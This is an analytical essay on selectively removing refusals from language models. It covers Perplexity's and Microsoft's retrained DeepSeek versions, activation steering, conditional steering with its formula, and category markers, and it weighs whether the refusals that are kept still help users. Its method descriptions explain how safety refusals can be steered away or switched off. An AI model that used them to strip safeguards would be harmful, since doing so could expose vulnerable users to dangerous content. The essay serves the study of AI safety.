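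The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that, to prepare its data, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and used them to develop a system that detects censorship in several languages. The company used this system to collect 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored answers. Perplexity said finding accurate, well-reasoned answers to these prompts was one of the hardest parts of the work, and it didn't disclose where the answers came from.

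Hartford started from a base model, so he could delete refusals from the training data without writing replacements. Perplexity started from a finished assistant that already avoided certain subjects, so it had to train the model on examples of good answers. This let Perplexity choose which subjects to change. A model trained only on better answers about Chinese politics isn't directly trained to answer questions about explosives.

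Casper and colleagues cite research in which even benign fine-tuning made models more willing to produce harmful content. Someone who retrains a model on harmless answers to political questions therefore can't assume that it will still refuse requests about weapons.

The model card for Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports two checks. Human annotators and language models judged answers to more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects, looking for evasive or overly sanitised replies. The company also ran standard tests of mathematics and reasoning, on which the new model did about as well as the original. The card reports no test of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Perplexity chose carefully which refusals to remove, but these checks don't show whether the others were affected.

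Microsoft did more to keep the other refusals. According to the model card for *MAI-DS-R1*, the company trained the model on about 350,000 multilingual examples covering subjects with reported biases, and added 110,000 safety and non-compliance examples from Tulu 3, an instruction dataset. Almost a quarter of the training examples therefore did not concern Chinese politics. In a data summary, Microsoft (2025) explains that it combined the two sets to make the model more responsive on blocked topics while also reducing harmful outputs.

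Microsoft's staff compiled the political examples for *MAI-DS-R1* themselves, but they didn't write all the answers. According to the model's catalogue entry, the company ran both sets of questions through DeepSeek-R1 to produce the reasoning and the final answers. This saves a lot of writing, but DeepSeek-R1 was the model that avoided the political questions, so Microsoft must have had some way of obtaining or selecting usable answers.

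Microsoft then tested both the refusals it wanted to remove and those it wanted to keep. The new model answered 99.3% of 3,300 prompts about blocked subjects in 11 languages. (The model card has "blocked" instead of "answered", evidently by mistake.) Microsoft also scored the answers for relevance, because a model can stop refusing and still talk about something else. On 320 requests from HarmBench, the public test set that DreamFast also used, the new model produced less harmful content than the original.

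The HarmBench requests cover eight subjects, with about 40 requests on each. Even if a model refused all 40 requests on a subject, it might still comply with up to 7% of similar ones. A test of this size is too small to guarantee that a model refuses requests about weapons, but it would reveal a serious loss of refusals.

Unblocking the political subjects seems to have taken much more preparation than keeping the other refusals. Microsoft had to develop 350,000 examples to unblock those subjects, but it took the examples for keeping refusals from an existing public dataset, which a hobbyist could also use. At Microsoft's ratio, someone who had collected 10,000 good answers to requests for dark fiction would add about 3,100 safety examples. Nobody has shown that this ratio works for fiction or on a small model, but it would be a sensible place to start.

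Political censorship may also be unusually easy to separate from other refusals, because the restricted subjects involve particular people, places and events that a classifier can recognise fairly reliably. The boundary between a violent story and a request for instructions is less clear. These two releases are good evidence that a company can target one kind of contested refusal, but weaker evidence that it could do the same for erotica or horror.

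### Steering a model away from political refusals

Few hobbyists could afford to retrain DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), a paper from the company Multiverse Computing, describes removing political refusals without retraining. It uses activation steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in a model's activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

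The researchers began with 1,497 prompts on politically sensitive subjects and 3,712 on other matters, such as programming, arithmetic and ordinary conversation. Many of the political prompts came from existing datasets, so anyone repeating the work wouldn't have to write those. The model produced several answers to each prompt, and a language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. The researchers combined these judgements into a score for each prompt, from −1 (the model complies) to 1 (it refuses), giving more weight to the answers the model was more likely to produce.

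Their judge also counted some answers that don't look like refusals. In one example, the model gave a bland account of how the government promotes a healthy internet and how lively public debate is in China. A phrase list would not flag this answer, but the judge counted it as a refusal because it repeated the official line and avoided the question. This method can therefore catch some of the soft censorship that a filter like Hartford's would leave in place.

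García-Ferrero and his co-authors then calculated a direction, starting with the usual difference between the averages for refused and answered prompts. They reduced the influence of any pattern that varied widely among the answered prompts, since such a pattern is less likely to have much to do with refusing. This should give a more precise direction than the plain difference.

Finally, the software tried many versions of the adjustment. Among those that removed enough political refusals, it chose the one that least affected 128 conversations the model already handled without refusing. Heretic searches in much the same way. The main difference is that the refusals here were all political, so the search did not favor adjustments that also removed refusals about weapons.

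The method almost completely removed the political refusals from a model with 80 billion parameters. García-Ferrero and colleagues report that the model maintained its safety on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, and that its general abilities stayed close to their original level. The method also worked on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small enough for a home computer. Applying it in reverse made a model refuse to discuss political subjects at all.

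This result is more promising for selective removal than the experiments by Joad's team, in which directions from a single kind of refusal either removed very little or also affected other kinds. The refined calculation may explain the difference, or political refusals in Chinese models may depend less on the general representation of harm. A developer may well have trained a model to avoid Chinese politics with different examples from those used to train it to refuse bomb-making requests. If so, the same method might work less well for erotica, which a developer is more likely to have grouped with harmful content.

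The search did not test refusals of hazardous requests. Those refusals survived, but the researchers knew this only because they checked afterwards. A hobbyist who copied the method but skipped that check could get a much less selective result without noticing.

### Steering only when a condition is met

García-Ferrero's adjustment applies to every request, whatever its subject. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adjusts the model for some requests and not others, depending on their subject. It uses one direction for refusing and a separate one for each subject.

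To find the refusal direction, they took 100 ordinary instructions and paired each with 100 typical refusal openings and 100 typical openings of a helpful answer. For example, a request to explain dark matter appeared both with an apology and with "Sure!". Because both groups contain the same instructions, the difference between them should reflect refusal rather than the harmfulness of the request.

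The researchers then calculated a direction for each subject by comparing requests on that subject with requests on others. When someone sends a prompt, the software measures how closely the model's activations match the subject's direction. If the match passes a threshold, the software changes the activations h to:

h + f × a × v

Here v is the refusal direction and a is the strength of the change. The switch f is 1 if the request matches the subject and 0 if it doesn't. A positive a makes the model more likely to refuse, and a negative a makes it more likely to answer.

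If a maker sets a to a negative value for sexual content, a request for a love scene matches the subject, so f is 1 and the software weakens the refusal. A question about photosynthesis and a request for an explosive don't match, so f is 0 and the activations don't change. The model answers the photosynthesis question and still refuses the explosive request.

Conditional steering avoids much of the difficulty with abliteration. Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions but depend on a shared core, so permanently editing that core weakens many of them. Conditional steering also changes the core, but only while the model is answering a request on the chosen subject. The maker has to distinguish between subjects, which seems easier than distinguishing between refusals.

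Lee and colleagues first used the method to add refusals. They tested it on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The table gives the results for three of their models.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before | After | Harmless prompts refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0% | 2.2% |
| B | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| C | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The side effects on harmless requests were small, whereas adding the refusal direction without the condition made models refuse those requests as well. Model C is the most relevant to Hartford's idea of composable alignment because it started with few refusals and gained most of its refusals without retraining. Someone could in principle take a model with no refusals and add back only those about weapons.

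The team then tried finer distinctions, with separate conditions for sexual content, hate speech, crime planning, legal opinions and health advice. They could add or remove refusals on a single subject. Because the experiment covered both sexual content and crime planning, it is unusually close to the choice facing someone who wants to remove only some of a model's refusals.

When the researchers removed some refusals and added others in the same model, the added refusals often became less effective because the rules could conflict. For example, a story in which lovers plan a robbery might match both a rule for answering sexual content and a rule for refusing crime planning. The maker would need to decide which rule takes priority.

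The method also depends on how distinct a subject is. In another experiment, the researchers made a model answer requests on one subject and refuse everything else. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which overlap more with other subjects. It also worked for subjects the researchers had not used in training, including gambling and malware. But dark fiction overlaps heavily with crime and weapons, so the switch would probably make more mistakes there.

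None of this required much work by the standards of AI research. The finer conditions used 700 training prompts per subject, and the researchers used software to create them from ordinary prompts. Adding more examples stopped helping beyond a certain number. Most of the experiments take less than an hour to repeat, and the researchers published their code in 2024, a year before Heretic appeared.

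The method is awkward to distribute, however, because unlike abliteration it leaves the weights unchanged and needs extra software to check each request and adjust the activations. A maker who uploaded only the model file would be sharing the original model, and the people who make quantized copies would have nothing new to copy. The method therefore suits a company that runs a model for its customers much better than a hobbyist who publishes files.

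Later research has mostly served such companies. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reviews several successors to conditional steering. One varies the strength of the steering according to how harmful the request seems, another uses a small monitor to decide when to steer, and a third constrains the steering so that it has little effect on harmless requests. *ALTSTEER* itself steers the model from a refusal towards a constructive alternative. All of these methods try to strengthen refusals of harmful requests without making the model refuse harmless ones. Like Heretic, they distinguish only between harmful and harmless requests, and they don't offer a separate control for erotica.

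### Training a model with separate controls

A developer can also train a model to have a separate control for each category of refusal. The developer starts every refusal in the instruction dataset with a special marker that names its category, such as weapons or sexual content, and starts every ordinary answer with a marker for answering. After training, the model begins each reply with a marker, which strongly influences what follows.

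The person running the model can then change how likely it is to produce each marker. If asked for a love scene, the model might assign a 70% probability to the marker for refusing sexual content and 30% to the marker for answering. If the user blocks the first marker, the model will probably choose the second and write the scene. The marker for weapons remains available, so the model still refuses a request for an explosive.

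Such markers might also change how the model represents refusals internally. Khindkar and Povarova summarise a 2026 study in which Alagharu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with category markers, found separable directions that matched the categories, and used them to control several kinds of refusal. This suggests that kinds of refusal overlap in ordinary models partly because of how developers train them, and that different training can reduce the overlap.

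The controls may still affect one another. If a model has learned to refuse a violent story under either of two categories, blocking one marker may lead it to use the other. Khindkar and Povarova found another possible side effect in their own experiments with an ordinary model. When they added the direction for harmful requests to prompts about the model itself, the model still refused most of them but gave different reasons. Words and phrases associated with content safety became about four times as common.

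Category markers require someone to label every refusal in the training data by subject, which Hartford's phrase filter avoided in 2023. One model can then serve people with different preferences, because each user can choose which markers to block. A developer such as Meta or Alibaba is in the best position to do the labeling, since it already has the refusals and knows why it included them. It might not want to, because the markers would also give every user a simple way to switch off the weapons refusals.

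### What selective removal requires

The table compares the main projects with an ordinary release made with Heretic.

| | Hermes 4 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 | Conditional steering | Ordinary Heretic release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | 166 test prompts in 32 categories | 40,000 prompts on about 300 subjects | 350,000 political and 110,000 safety examples | 700 training prompts per subject | Harmful and harmless prompts, not sorted further |
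| Computing | 71,616 processor hours for the largest model | Retraining of a very large model | Retraining of a very large model | No retraining | Sometimes minutes on ordinary hardware |
| Staff time | Unpublished; nine authors | Unpublished | Unpublished | About an hour to repeat most experiments | Little |
| Written policy on categories | Three kinds of refusal to keep | A list of subjects to unblock | Subjects to unblock, plus safety data | One rule per subject | None |
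| Test of what was kept | Part of a single total | None reported | 320 harmful requests | 500 test prompts per category | Usually none by subject |

Perplexity and Microsoft used a lot of computing power because DeepSeek-R1 is enormous, and Nous did because it was training a whole assistant, so these projects are a poor guide to how much computing selective removal itself requires. Conditional steering needs no retraining. A hobbyist with a small model could probably use any of these approaches except category markers, and might manage even those with software to do the labelling.

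Staff time is harder to compare. Someone can repeat the steering experiments in an hour only because seven researchers already designed the method, chose the subjects and checked the test prompts by hand. A hobbyist who wanted to separate dark fiction from weapons would have to redo some of this work, since no existing set of conditions makes exactly that distinction.

The most consistent difference is that every selective project had to write a policy stating which subjects it would treat differently, while an ordinary Heretic user never has to consider the question. These policies are short. Nous chose three categories out of 32, and a hobbyist could write an equally simple policy in an afternoon. But the hobbyist would then have to defend it to users who disagreed, and might gain little from doing so.

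Microsoft and Perplexity could expect to gain more from removing only some refusals than community developers could. Microsoft sells AI to businesses, which have good reason to want a model that discusses Chinese politics and to avoid one that explains chemical weapons. Perplexity could advertise its version as free of a foreign government's censorship, which would appeal to many American customers. Someone who publishes a dark fiction model under a username has no comparable market.

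Hobbyists may have made selective releases too, but these would be hard to find without a common label.

The public response to the two DeepSeek versions is a poor guide to what people want. The Hugging Face page for R1 1776 showed 57,030 downloads in a month, 12 quantized versions and 48 Spaces that used it. The page for MAI-DS-R1 showed 284 downloads. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, no provider on the service has offered Microsoft's model since 12 December 2025.

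The difference between the two counts may not mean that users rejected the version with more safeguards. Perplexity published its model first and gave it a memorable name, and the counts may come from different months. Perplexity also hadn't set out to remove refusals of hazardous requests, so people who chose its model weren't necessarily looking for help with weapons. Both models are far too large for most home computers, and hobbyists had little reason to try a second version that answered the same political questions.

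### Whether kept refusals make a difference

The obvious objection to selective removal is that someone else can remove the remaining refusals. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can remove the safeguards from any model, so developers can only hope to make removal sufficiently burdensome. Heretic has made removal much easier. If a maker spends a week preserving the weapons refusals, somebody else may be able to remove them in ten minutes and publish the result under a similar name.

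This is a strong objection if the purpose is to stop a determined attacker, who can download a fully uncensored model instead. But it applies equally to the original developers. Anyone can strip the refusals from an open-weight model released by Google or OpenAI, yet few people would conclude that those companies should publish their models with no refusals.

Most people use a model as they find it. At the download rate Casper and colleagues give, OpenAI's unaltered gpt-oss-120b would take less than five months to match Weidmann's total for all models made with Heretic. This suggests that a model's default behaviour reaches many more people than its altered versions do. It doesn't show that millions of individuals considered removing the refusals and decided against it, because many of the downloads may come from businesses and automated systems.

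Defaults probably matter among users of uncensored models too. If a popular release kept its weapons refusals, so would its quantized copies. Some users would complain and switch models, but someone who only wanted horror stories might never notice the refusals.

A selective release improves safety only when people use it instead of a fully uncensored model. People who would otherwise have used an unaltered model would end up with fewer refusals than before. To attract users of fully uncensored models, the release would have to be at least as good at fiction as those models and easy to find for people who search for "uncensored".

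The remaining refusals would then mostly help people who had no harmful plan when they downloaded the model. For example, the self-harm exception in Nous's test might help someone who installs a model to write horror stories and, months later, asks it about suicide during a crisis. That person is unlikely to look for another model or use a tool to remove its refusals first, so the response of the model already on their computer matters.
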